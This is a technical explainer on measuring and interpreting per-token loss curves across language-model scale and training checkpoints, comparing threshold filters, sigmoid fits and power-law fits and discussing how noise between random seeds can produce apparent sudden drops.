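Each row of the matrix is one token's loss curve, and the average of each column is a point on the aggregate curve. The entries in a row have to be losses on the same prediction, so the models need a common tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If one model treats "Manchester" as a single token and another splits it into "Man" and "chester", their losses don't belong in the same row. Adding up the losses on the pieces gives the loss on the whole word, but then the row describes a word instead of a token.

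The models being compared should train on the same text, so that a drop in loss reflects scale. Suppose a 410-million-parameter model can name the mayor of a small town and a 160-million-parameter model can't. If they trained on different text, perhaps only the larger one's data included the name. When checkpoints are compared, the text should also be in the same order, since otherwise one model might have trained on a page about the town just before the checkpoint and the other might not have reached that page yet.

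The Pythia suite avoids these problems. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, using the same tokenizer and data order. They released 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. They also released a tool that reconstructs the text used in each training step, so anyone can look up what a model was trained on before a drop.

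| Model | Parameters, excluding embeddings | Multiple of the previous size | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70m | 19 million | | 6 |
| 160m | 85 million | 4.5 | 12 |
| 410m | 302 million | 3.6 | 24 |
| 1b | 806 million | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1.4b | 1.2 billion | 1.5 | 24 |
| 2.8b | 2.5 billion | 2.1 | 32 |
| 6.9b | 6.4 billion | 2.6 | 32 |
| 12b | 11.3 billion | 1.8 | 36 |

The sizes in the model names include all parameters, but Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without the embeddings, which convert tokens to and from the network's internal representation.

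These matrices can be large. Michaud and colleagues scored 10 million tokens with seven Pythia models, which gives 70 million losses. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used over 110,000 tokens as rows and more than 1,400 checkpoints as columns. Wang and colleagues have published a matrix with a million rows.

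### Filtering by thresholds

The simplest way to classify the rows is to set a few conditions on the losses. Michaud's filter for Pythia models selects tokens whose loss plateaus across the two smaller models and is low for the larger one. It keeps a token if the 70m and 160m models have losses within 1 bit of each other and the 410m model has a loss under 0.5 bits. This means the probabilities that the two smaller models give the correct token differ by at most a factor of two, and the 410m model gives it a probability of more than 70%.

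These conditions alone also admit tokens that were never hard to predict. A token with losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits satisfies both, and losses near zero are the most common. So the filter also needs a minimum starting loss, such as 3 bits for the 160m model.

A filter like this is fast, and it's easy to see why it selected a given token. It is good for finding examples but bad for counting sudden drops, because it misses so many. It only detects drops between 160m and 410m, and it ignores what happens in larger models. It also rejects any token that remains partly unpredictable. If two words are equally plausible in some context, the loss might fall abruptly from 9 bits to 1 bit and go no lower, and the filter would discard the token.

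### Fitting a sigmoid

Wang and colleagues instead fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the whole row:

$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma\big(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a$ is the position on the scale axis. Well before the drop, $\sigma$ is close to 0 and the loss is $\ell^{\text{post}} + \Delta$, the upper plateau. Well after it, $\sigma$ is close to 1 and the loss is $\ell^{\text{post}}$, the lower plateau. The fit describes the drop between them with three numbers:

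- The learning time $\tau$ is the center of the drop, where the loss is halfway between the plateaus.
- The drop size $\Delta$ is the difference between the plateaus. Wang and colleagues allow it to be negative, so the same formula can describe a token whose loss rises.
- The sharpness $\lambda$ determines how quickly the loss moves from one plateau to the other. The slope is steepest at $\tau$, where it equals $\Delta\lambda/4$.

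Sharpness is easier to interpret as a width. The completed fraction of the drop is $\sigma(\lambda(a-\tau))$. It equals 10% when $e^{-\lambda(a-\tau)} = 9$, which happens at $a = \tau - \ln 9/\lambda$. By symmetry, it equals 90% at $a = \tau + \ln 9/\lambda$. The distance between these points is

$$w = \frac{2\ln 9}{\lambda} \approx \frac{4.39}{\lambda}.$$

The unit of $\lambda$ is the inverse of the axis unit, so $\lambda$ is per step if the axis counts training steps and per token if it counts training tokens. For model size, Wang and colleagues use the computation the model performs per token, in GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations), so $\lambda$ is per GFLOP. They report a median sharpness of 0.313 but don't give its unit, so the median width is 14 in unknown units. This could be 14 checkpoints or 14,000 steps. It is unlikely to be 14 steps, because widely spaced checkpoints couldn't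 resolve such a brief drop.

How sudden a drop looks also depends on whether the step axis is logarithmic. Wang and colleagues fit their sigmoids on the raw axis, where two drops that each take 14,000 steps have the same $\lambda$, even if one is centered at step 20,000 and the other at step 120,000. The early drop lasts from step 13,000 to 27,000, more than a doubling of training, while the late one lasts from 113,000 to 127,000, an increase of only 12%. On a logarithmic axis, the late drop therefore looks much more sudden.

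The sigmoid's main advantage over the filter is that it can find a drop anywhere on the axis, even if the loss doesn't end near zero. But it can represent only one main drop per token. If a token's loss falls in two steps, the fit still returns a single $\tau$, either near the larger step or between the two. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* (2026), which tracks token losses in OLMo-2 models, describes the curves as often noisy and without an obvious common formula, so a sigmoid may be the wrong shape for many of them. Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid to extract the dominant drop from noisy data and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

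A fitted learning time is also unreliable if it lies outside the observed range. A token the model learned before the first checkpoint shows only its lower plateau, and one it hasn't learned by the last checkpoint shows only its upper plateau. When Wang and colleagues compared learning times between two runs on a synthetic arithmetic task, they could use only the 5,955 of 10,000 test examples that had a drop within the observed range in both runs.

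### Breakthroughness and linearity

Two older scores need no curve fitting. They come from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models, whose creators wanted to separate tasks that improve steadily with scale from those that improve suddenly. Let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be a model family's performance in order of increasing scale, with higher values being better. For a token, we can use $y = -\ell$. The overall improvement $I$ is the difference between the best and worst values, with a minus sign if the best comes at the smaller scale. The scores are

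$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\,(y_{j+1}-y_j)^2}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_{j+1}-y_j)^2}}.$$

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in that linearity uses the mean of the squared changes and breakthroughness uses the median. One huge jump raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median. So if nearly all the improvement happens in one jump, the denominator of breakthroughness is tiny and the score is very high. If performance improves by the same amount at each of $n$ steps, both scores equal $n$, the highest linearity possible. With a single jump and no other change, linearity is only $\sqrt{n}$. Because the scores depend on the number of steps, we can't compare a score from six model sizes with one from 143 checkpoints.

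In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used this distinction to pick out 12 "linearity" tasks and 6 "breakthroughness" tasks. They plotted accuracy against perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of the aggregate loss in nats) rather than against size or steps. Accuracy on the breakthroughness tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, or about 2.1 nats. Using aggregate loss as the horizontal axis puts models of different sizes on a common scale, but it no longer shows how much data or how many parameters the improvement required.

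The scores describe a particular set of training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the same task could score high on either measure depending on the random seed.

### Four invented tokens

The following losses, in bits, are made up to show how these methods behave on six Pythia sizes.

| Token | 70m | 160m | 410m | 1b | 1.4b | 2.8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
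| Sudden | 7.9 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradual | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Worsening | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Noisy | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The token whose loss rises with model size might come from a document that misquotes a famous line. Larger models predict the original line better, so they assign more probability to the correct word and have a higher loss on the misquoted one.

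The filter combines Michaud's two conditions with a loss of at least 3 bits at 160m. The sigmoid's axis is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count without embeddings, so $\lambda$ is per tenfold increase in size and a width of 1 means a factor of 10. A drop counts as sudden if the sigmoid comes within 0.5 bits of every value, $\Delta$ is at least 2 bits, and the 10–90% width is less than a factor of 10. The exponential decay in the previous section has a 10–90% width of a factor of 22.

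| Token | Filter | $\Delta$ (bits) | $\lambda$ | Width (factor) | Sigmoid rule | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | keep | 7.8 | 12 or more | 2.3 or less | keep | 2.4 | 78 |
| Gradual | reject | 6.0 | 1.7 | 380 | reject | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Worsening | reject | −3.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | reject | −3.5 | −6.8 |
| Noisy | keep | no good fit | | | reject | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The filter keeps the noisy token because its loss is low at 410m, and doesn't test for the jump back up to 3.9 bits at 1b. The sigmoid rule rejects the token because a falling sigmoid can't rise, so it must miss one of those two values by at least 1.75 bits. Conversely, if the sudden token had lost its 7 bits between 410m and 1b instead, the sigmoid rule would still keep it but the filter would reject it.

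A good sigmoid fit isn't enough to show that a drop is sudden. For the gradual token, a sigmoid comes within 0.05 bits of all six losses, even though the curve has no clear plateau at either end. The fit gives a learning time of about 250 million parameters and a total drop of 6 bits, but the measured drop is only 4.3 bits and the rest is extrapolated. With four adjustable numbers and only six data points, a sigmoid can closely match many curves that don't look like sudden drops. Only the width shows that this drop is gradual. Without the condition on $\Delta$, the sigmoid rule would also accept the worsening token, because its loss rises over a fairly narrow range.

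The fit can't determine how steep the sudden token's drop is, because no model has a size inside the drop. Any $\lambda$ above about 12 fits about equally well, and if the drop is very steep, $\tau$ could be almost anywhere between 85 and 302 million parameters. Breakthroughness easily distinguishes this token from the others, but its value of 78 means little because it depends on tiny changes along the plateaus. Halving those changes would roughly double the score.

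### Maps of loss curves

All of these rules look for a shape specified in advance, but a map of the curves can also reveal unexpected shapes. With 143 checkpoints, each row of the matrix is a point in 143-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the points vary most, and plotting the points along the first two gives a flat map where tokens with similar curves tend to be close together. Michaud's interactive plot of Pythia training curves lets readers explore token curves visually. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* recommends PCA for studying how networks learn different parts of their data, along with hidden Markov models, which divide a training run into distinct phases.

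Unless researchers rescale the rows first, a map usually separates tokens mainly by how high their losses are, which can hide differences in shape. Two equally sudden drops at steps 10,000 and 100,000 also end up far apart, because their losses are very different at the checkpoints in between. Many tokens with identical drops at different times would form a curved band ordered by learning time, not a cluster, so sudden drops can be common even if the map shows no tight cluster of them. A map is most useful for choosing which tokens to look at, and counting the sudden drops still requires a fit or filter.

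### What limits the resolution

The full Pythia suite gives each token at most eight points on the model-size axis. The 410m model has 3.6 times as many non-embedding parameters as the 160m model, so a drop spread over a threefold increase in size could fall entirely between them and look just as abrupt as one spread over a 1% increase.

The models also differ in more than size. The 1b model has only 16 layers, while the much smaller 410m model has 24, and Biderman and colleagues used lower learning rates for most of the larger models. If predicting a token depends on having many layers, its loss could rise at 1b and fall again at 1.4b, which would look like noise on a plot of loss against size.

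Adding models from other families usually also changes the tokenizer and training data. Wang and colleagues instead trained their own models, with 60 variants between about 400 million and 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. For the data axis, they did another 50 runs on 1 to 35 billion tokens. This gives much finer coverage, but they also tuned the training settings separately at each scale to get close to the best possible loss, so two neighboring points on a token's curve can differ in their settings as well as their scale.

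Dense checkpoints are much easier to get, and their spacing matters as much as their number. Pythia has 91 checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 100,000, but only 10 from step 1,000 to step 10,000, and one between steps 512 and 2,000. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, spaced theirs more evenly on a logarithmic scale. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at first and widened the gap in proportion to the step number, until it reached 25,000 steps at the end of a million-step run. Each run has 222 checkpoints, about 40 of them between steps 1,000 and 10,000, four times as many as Pythia. They also trained five runs, so they could measure how much each token's curve varies by chance.

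The resources needed to locate these tokens depend mostly on whether the models already exist. Michaud and colleagues evaluated four Pythia models at 143 checkpoints each, 572 evaluations in total, and estimated that this took at most some hundreds of hours on an A100, a data-center GPU. The losses for 10 million tokens at 143 checkpoints take up about 6 gigabytes, while 154 checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter model take up about 3.7 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training models takes more compute than evaluating existing ones. Wang and colleagues used 133 A100-days for the training-step axis, 358 for data and 422 for model size, and they name the resources needed for tuning, dense checkpoints and curve fitting as the main obstacle to covering more models.

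## What do the loss curves of individual tokens look like in real language models?

Michaud and colleagues looked through many single-token loss curves in 2023 and found that most didn't drop in a single step. The curves came from 10 million tokens they had scored with seven Pythia models, which ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The largest model's mean loss didn't fit the power law, so they used only the other six to measure the exponent, which was 0.083.

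On some tokens, the loss dropped once, at a particular model size. More typically, it fell at several sizes. In the quantization model, this can only happen if predicting the token depends on several quanta that the models learn at different scales. Michaud and colleagues called such tokens polygenic, like a trait that depends on many genes. They concluded from inspecting curves that most tokens are polygenic, but gave no count. The conclusion also assumes that the theory is correct, and they admitted that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth than to assume that most predictions depend on many discrete quanta.

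The distribution of losses didn't match the simple theory either. In the parity task, the loss on each problem is about 1 bit before the network learns it and about 0 afterward, so a histogram of the losses has two peaks. The Pythia losses had a single peak, near zero. This rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which every token falls from the same upper loss to the same lower one, but it doesn't rule out sudden drops. If one token falls from 11 bits to 4, another from 6 to 0.5 and another from 3 to 2, there is no reason to expect a second peak, however abrupt the drops are.

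### Tokens that get worse

Researchers who followed tokens through training, instead of comparing finished models, found many tokens whose loss rises. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* used checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and about 102,000 tokens from Project Gutenberg books. The researchers fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity over time and sorted the tokens into rising, falling and stagnant. Only about 60% of tokens fit any of these groups, and many of the others fluctuated too much to show a clear trend.

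The stagnant tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and the later parts of words. The rising tokens had no obvious pattern in their parts of speech or positions, but they weren't just noise. In larger models, the perplexity of the tokens that got worse in the 1.3-billion-parameter model first rose and then fell. So a token that seems to be getting steadily worse may start to improve at a larger scale. A straight line captures only the direction of a trend, so these groups don't show whether the falls were sudden or gradual.

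In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured how often the loss on individual tokens rises or falls. They trained TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They saved a checkpoint every billion tokens and recorded the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss stayed low on 51% of them, fell on 26%, rose on 12% and stayed high on 11%. Only about twice as many tokens had falling loss as rising loss. A model trained from scratch has much more left to learn, so we expect a larger share of its tokens to improve.

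*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* gives the most detail about the shapes of these curves. The researchers followed a million tokens through five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model. In earlier work, two of them had fitted a sigmoid to each word's average curve over all its occurrences. The curve for a single occurrence can have both peaks and dips, so this study used a flexible curve with 25 segments instead. The researchers measured "forgetting" by adding up all the rises along the fitted curve.

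A model can forget a token and still end up predicting it very well. For example, 269 tokens were in both the top 5% for forgetting and the bottom 5% for final loss. On 92% of these, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. If we compared only the first and last checkpoints, these tokens would look like ones the model had learned without forgetting.

One reason for the rises is that the way a model predicts tokens changes during training. Around step 1,000, the predictions in these runs most closely resembled the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text, and later the statistics of two-token sequences, then three-, four- and five-token sequences. A common word in an unusual place can have its lowest loss early, while the model still predicts common words everywhere, and its loss can rise once the model takes the preceding words into account. The researchers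 examined 122 tokens that were very improbable given the four tokens before them and that seemed to have been learned very early. On 89% of them, the loss reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps and then rose and fluctuated by more than 2.5 bits. Even when the loss on such tokens rises, the model's new predictions may match text in general better than the old ones did.

### Rebuilding the aggregate curve from single tokens

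In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, concluded that the loss on a typical token has one main fall, rather than the several improvements that Michaud and colleagues saw. Wang and colleagues attribute the shape of the aggregate curve to the timing of these falls. They used over 110 training runs and 1,178 A100-days of computation, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. To study how loss changes over training steps, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code.

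Their method starts with the sigmoid fits described in the previous section, which give each token a learning time $\tau_i$, a drop size $\Delta_i$ and a sharpness $\lambda_i$. If $s_i$ is the fraction of the drop that is complete at point $a$, the loss falls at the rate

$$-\frac{d\ell_i}{da} = \lambda_i\,\Delta_i\,s_i\,(1-s_i).$$

This is a bump centered on the learning time, when half the drop is complete. The area under the bump is the total drop $\Delta_i$. Wang and colleagues call the bump a learning pulse. A token helps lower the mean loss only during its pulse.

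They then separate the shape of the pulses from their timing. For the shape, they slide all the pulses along the axis until their centers coincide and take the average, $g$, which serves as a shared pulse. For the timing, they count how many tokens have each learning time, which gives a distribution $p(\tau)$ that they call the learning-time spectrum. To rebuild the slope of the aggregate loss, they put a copy of the shared pulse at every learning time, in proportion to the number of tokens there, and add up the copies:

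$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

This operation is called a convolution. At step 50,000, for example, tokens with a learning time of 50,000 contribute the pulse's height at its center, tokens with a learning time of 45,000 contribute its height 5,000 steps after the center, and so on for every other learning time.

Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens from the 1.5-billion-parameter run into 40 groups by learning time, and the groups had very similar average pulses. The spectrum of learning times had a long, roughly power-law tail, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. The rebuilt slope closely matched the measured one, and they report the same result for the data and model-size axes.

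The power law in the loss follows from the power law in the learning times. If the share of tokens not yet learned at step $a$ is proportional to $a^{-\alpha}$, and learning a token lowers its loss by the same average amount at every stage, then the excess loss is also proportional to $a^{-\alpha}$. The argument is the same as in the quantization model, with learning times in place of quanta. Learning times are more useful here because researchers can estimate one for each token, while nobody can count quanta.

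Wang and colleagues checked the method on much smaller models, with 19 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens. Across four combinations of training text and tokenizer, $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measured slope that the rebuilt slope accounts for, was between 0.955 and 0.988. It was highest for a model trained on computer code. These high values show that the summary loses little information, but they don't show that it can predict a curve nobody has measured, because the spectrum and the shared pulse are computed from the same losses as the measured slope.

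The paper describes its architecture inconsistently. In the main text, the 1.5-billion-parameter model is described as dense, meaning that all its parameters take part in every prediction. In the appendix, the main experiments are described as using mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. The 290-million-parameter model on the data axis was a mixture-of-experts model, so the appendix may be loosely worded. If so, the main results already cover both architectures, and the small dense models add less than the appendix suggests.

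### Why would learning times have a long tail?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the long tail comes from the hierarchical structure of language. Suppose each level of complexity has $m$ times as many patterns as the level below it, and each pattern is $q$ times rarer and takes $s$ times as long to learn. They assume that the model learns a token when it learns the last pattern the token depends on.

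Their derivation counts patterns, and there are more patterns at every level. To get from patterns to tokens, we also have to weight each pattern by its frequency. The share of tokens whose last pattern is at level $j$ is then proportional to $(m/q)^j$, which shrinks with each level if $q > m$. Since the learning time at that level is proportional to $s^j$, the share of tokens not yet learned at time $t$ is

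$$\text{share not yet learned} \propto t^{-\ln(q/m)/\ln s}.$$

With $m = 2$ and $q = s = 3$, the exponent is 0.37. When $s = q$, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, and the formula gives the same exponent for training steps as the quantization model.

The assumption about the last pattern also affects the shape of the curves, so the same hierarchy of patterns could produce either one drop or several. If a token's loss falls only once the model has learned every pattern the token needs, the curve has a single drop. If each pattern helps a little by itself, as with Michaud and colleagues' polygenic tokens, the loss falls in several stages.

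### A test with synthetic arithmetic

Researchers can't change the distribution of difficulty in ordinary text without changing other things too, so Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems. These combine additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. Longer expressions are harder, so the team could control the distribution of difficulty by choosing how often each length appeared. They trained the model on 51.2 million problems for 400,000 steps, counting only the loss on the final answer.

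When all lengths from 1 to 10 were equally common, the power law disappeared. The mean loss fell in close to a straight line, even though single answers still had sudden drops and the model still learned short expressions before long ones. A straight line is what we would expect if the model learned new answers at a constant rate. Under the quantization model's simple rule for training steps, learning time depends only on frequency, so a network would learn equally common quanta at about the same step and the mean loss would drop abruptly. In this experiment, longer expressions took more time to learn even though they were just as common. This is good evidence that sudden drops alone don't produce a power law, and that the distribution of learning times can determine the shape of the aggregate curve.

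They also tried a mix with expression lengths $n$ distributed in proportion to $n^{-2}$, so the shortest expressions were 100 times as common as the longest. The slope rebuilt from learning times and a shared pulse again matched the measured slope. This match is a weaker result than showing that a skewed mix restores the power law, which would have completed the experiment.

The arithmetic task is weaker evidence about the loss curves of ordinary words. Each problem has one right answer out of 23 possible ones, so the loss starts near $\ln 23 \approx 3.1$ nats, the loss of a random guess, and falls to almost zero. But an ordinary word often has several plausible alternatives, and a model can get partway to a good prediction in many ways, such as recognizing the topic or ruling out verbs.

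### A shared average can hide variety

The close match between the rebuilt and measured slopes seems to imply that all tokens have similar pulses, but it requires much less than that. Let $g_\tau$ be the average pulse of the tokens with learning time $\tau$. If we leave aside errors in the sigmoid fits, the slope of the mean loss is exactly

$$-\frac{dL}{da} = \int p(\tau)\,g_\tau(a-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

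Wang and colleagues replace $g_\tau$ with the overall average $g$. This changes nothing as long as the average pulse is the same at every learning time, however much individual pulses differ.

Suppose that all drops are the same size and that, at every learning time, half the tokens take 2,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% of their drop and the other half take 40,000. The convolution would still rebuild the slope perfectly, although half the tokens improve 20 times more slowly. The average pulse would also look sharp, because a pulse's height is proportional to its sharpness. The fast tokens would contribute 95% of the average pulse's height at its center but only half of the total improvement.

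The comparison of different kinds of text has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into seven categories, including mathematics, code and general web text, and calculated the cosine similarity between each category's average pulse and the overall average. All seven values were at least 0.999. The measure is fairly sensitive, since two sigmoid pulses have a similarity of only 0.91 if one is twice as wide as the other. But the typical tokens in these categories differed more than the averages did. For English knowledge text, the median sharpness was 16% below the overall median. Widening a single pulse by that much would reduce its similarity to the original to about 0.994, but the reported value for this category was 1.000, so the average pulse doesn't simply reflect the median token.

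The size of the drops is another reason for caution. The median $\Delta$ was only 0.815, so the probability of the right token increased by a factor of 2.3 if the unit is nats, or 1.8 if it is bits. A token that started at 20% would end up at 45% or 35%. The median is probably this low partly because the fits allow rising losses, and partly because the model had already learned many tokens before the first checkpoint. Still, it is much smaller than the dramatic drops that make the best illustrations. To show curves from throughout the run, Wang and colleagues chose five "high-signal" examples from each of ten learning-time intervals. These 50 curves show that localized drops occur at every stage of training, but not how common they are.

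The shared pulse also conflicts with one explanation of why drops are sudden. In Nam and colleagues' solvable model, a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly, so a drop centered on step 100,000 should take ten times as many steps as one centered on step 10,000. Wang and colleagues line up their pulses by shifting but not stretching them, and find nearly the same shape, so early and late drops seem to take about the same number of steps. Perhaps the language model learns late tokens more abruptly than the theory predicts, or perhaps noise and the spacing of the checkpoints give all the average pulses a similar width. The widths of individual tokens' drops could help distinguish between the two.

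### Evidence for power laws in single tokens

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, presented at ICLR 2026, describes the curves very differently. The researchers trained OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on several amounts of text and recorded the loss on each validation token. The curves were noisy and had no obvious shape in common. Still, a power law fitted to a single token usually sloped downward, and power laws fit a substantial fraction of tokens well.

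The average loss followed a clean power law only when they included enough tokens, and the error of the fit fell rapidly as they added more. Any large collection of curves with different irregularities would probably behave like this, whether the individual improvements were sudden or gradual. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues also use power laws for groups of tokens, fitting one to each whole training sample to extrapolate its loss.

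Most of the irregularity of single tokens disappears when we average the loss over a dialect or a validation set. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 transformers and measured their loss on written English from different countries. The loss fell smoothly with computation for every country, but at different rates. For example, the gap between Canadian and US English narrowed, while the gaps for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened. *Universal scaling law* (2026) compares the training curves of OLMo models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. After rescaling, the curves for all ten sizes nearly coincided on each of 11 validation sets, with average deviations of 0.3% to 1.3%.

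### Can both descriptions be right?

Wang and colleagues and the OLMo-2 researchers agree that the aggregate power law comes from averaging many different curves. Based on representative curves from three runs, Wang and colleagues say that single tokens don't follow power laws, while the OLMo-2 researchers say that many do, at least approximately.

Part of the disagreement could come from fitting different formulas to similar curves. As we saw with the gradual token in the previous section, a sigmoid with a small $\lambda$ can closely match a curve that has no plateaus. A falling sigmoid is almost exactly exponential far to the right of its center, so it can match even an exponential decay as closely as we like if its center lies far enough before the first checkpoint.

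Power laws can be just as misleading. Suppose we train models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion tokens of text, and the loss on one particular token is 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 nats. This is as sudden as a drop can be. But the power law $1 + 3D^{-6}$, with $D$ in billions of tokens, comes within 0.05 nats of all six values. If the losses are 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1 instead, every power law misses at least one of them by 0.75 nats or more. (On a logarithmic axis, a power law with a floor bends in only one direction, whereas this curve has to bend in both.)

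So a power law can fit a sudden drop near the start of the measured range, but not one in the middle. In Wang and colleagues' spectrum, models learn many tokens early and few late. If the same is true of OLMo-2, a substantial fraction of its tokens could have steeply falling or nearly flat power-law fits because their sudden drops happened near or before the smallest amount of text tested. That would reconcile the two findings, but the OLMo-2 curves may really be gradual.

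Michaud and colleagues observed tokens that improve at several scales, which is harder to reconcile with a single drop per token. The sigmoid fits extract only the largest drop, so they don't show how many tokens also have smaller ones. If a token's loss falls by 3 bits at one point and by 1 bit at each of two others, Michaud and colleagues would call it polygenic, while Wang and colleagues would record one learning time and treat the rest as noise.

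### How the published curves could settle it

Wang and colleagues have published a million token curves from the training-step experiment, along with their fitting code, so anyone can compare the different descriptions on the same data. The most useful analysis would fit several formulas to each token:

| Formula | Constants to fit | Typical curve it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | No change within the measured range |
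| Power law with a floor | 3 | Gradual improvement that keeps slowing down |
| One sigmoid | 4 | One main fall, sudden or gradual |
| Two sigmoids | 7 | Two falls, or a rise and a fall |
| Flexible curve | about 25 | Repeated peaks and dips |

A formula with more constants nearly always fits better, so the comparison should use checkpoints held out of the fit. These should come in consecutive blocks. If we held out only every fifth checkpoint, each would be nearly the same model as its neighbors, and a flexible curve could do well just by following the noise.

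The single sigmoid could fit best even if the drops are gradual, so the analysis would also have to report the width of each token's drop, both in steps and relative to its learning time. It would be better to weight each token by how much its loss fell than to count tokens equally, because a majority of tokens could account for only a small part of the improvement. If tokens with one narrow drop account for most of the total improvement, Wang and colleagues are right about the typical token as well as the aggregate curve. If power laws or two sigmoids fit better for most of the improvement, learning times may still be a useful summary, but "stepwise" would be the wrong description of how a model learns most tokens.

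Another useful test would be to run the published code on artificial curves that have no sudden drops. One could generate a million smooth curves that improve at different rates, add noise similar to that in the real data, and rebuild the slope of their mean in the same way. If $R^2$ were still around 0.95 or higher, the high values for the small dense models wouldn't be evidence of sudden drops.

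Even a clear result would apply only to training steps, while Michaud and colleagues' observation concerns model size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* shows that the two can differ. On some benchmark tasks, performance rose sharply from one finished model to a larger one, but gradually over the course of training. Finding out how many tokens improve at several model sizes would require repeating the comparison on the losses from Wang and colleagues' 60 models of different sizes.

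## Are the sudden drops real, or products of noise and measurement?

Anyone who searches 10 million loss curves for sudden drops will find some, even if the models never learned anything suddenly. Two models that differ only in seed have slightly different losses on the same token, and among so many tokens, thousands of these chance differences may be large enough to look like learning. The choice of axis or metric can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. Even if neither noise nor measurement explains a drop, the network may have been improving all along in ways that the loss didn't show.

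### Selection from noise

Suppose a token's true loss is the same at two model sizes, but the luck of each training run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The difference between the two measured losses then has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ bits. A drop of 2 bits is 2.83 standard deviations, so its probability is

$$1 - \Phi(2.83) \approx 0.0023,$$

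where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.23% of tokens, or about 23,000 in 10 million, which is more than enough to fill a paper with convincing examples. The largest false drop would be about 3.7 bits, so noise of this kind couldn't explain a fall of 7 bits.

The number of false drops depends heavily on how noisy the losses are. The table shows how many 2-bit drops to expect by chance in 10 million tokens, with either one seed at each size or the average of five seeds.

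| Seed-to-seed standard deviation | One seed per size | Average of five seeds per size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 bits | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.5 bits | 23,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.75 bits | 300,000 | 120 |
| 1 bit | 790,000 | 7,800 |

These figures are for one pair of model sizes, but a series of seven models has six neighboring pairs. A rule that also requires a very low final loss, as Michaud's threshold filter does, is much harder to satisfy by chance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, a token with a true loss of 3 bits would need a fluctuation of five standard deviations to fall below 0.5 bits, which happens about three times in 10 million.

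Saving more checkpoints solves only part of the problem. A brief fluctuation within a run won't produce a lower plateau that lasts for 50 checkpoints. But if a run happens by chance to learn a token unusually early or well, that may affect the token's loss at every later checkpoint.

The noise also varies between tokens. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At each position in the text, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions, which is the average extra loss from using one model to predict tokens sampled from the other.

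The seeds' predictions became more alike until about step 256, when they reflected little more than overall word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged rapidly as the models began to use context, even though all the models were getting better at predicting text. After that, predictions slowly converged again among the larger models but hardly at all among the smallest. Predictions were most similar on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they differed more at the end of training than before it began.

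This casts doubt on many of the most appealing examples of sudden drops, because luck matters most for names and other rare content words. But different seeds gave similar predictions on tokens with a final loss close to zero, so a drop that ends near zero is probably more trustworthy than one that ends at 3 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens and compared whole predictions instead of the loss on the actual next token, so we can't use their results to determine which row of the table is most realistic.

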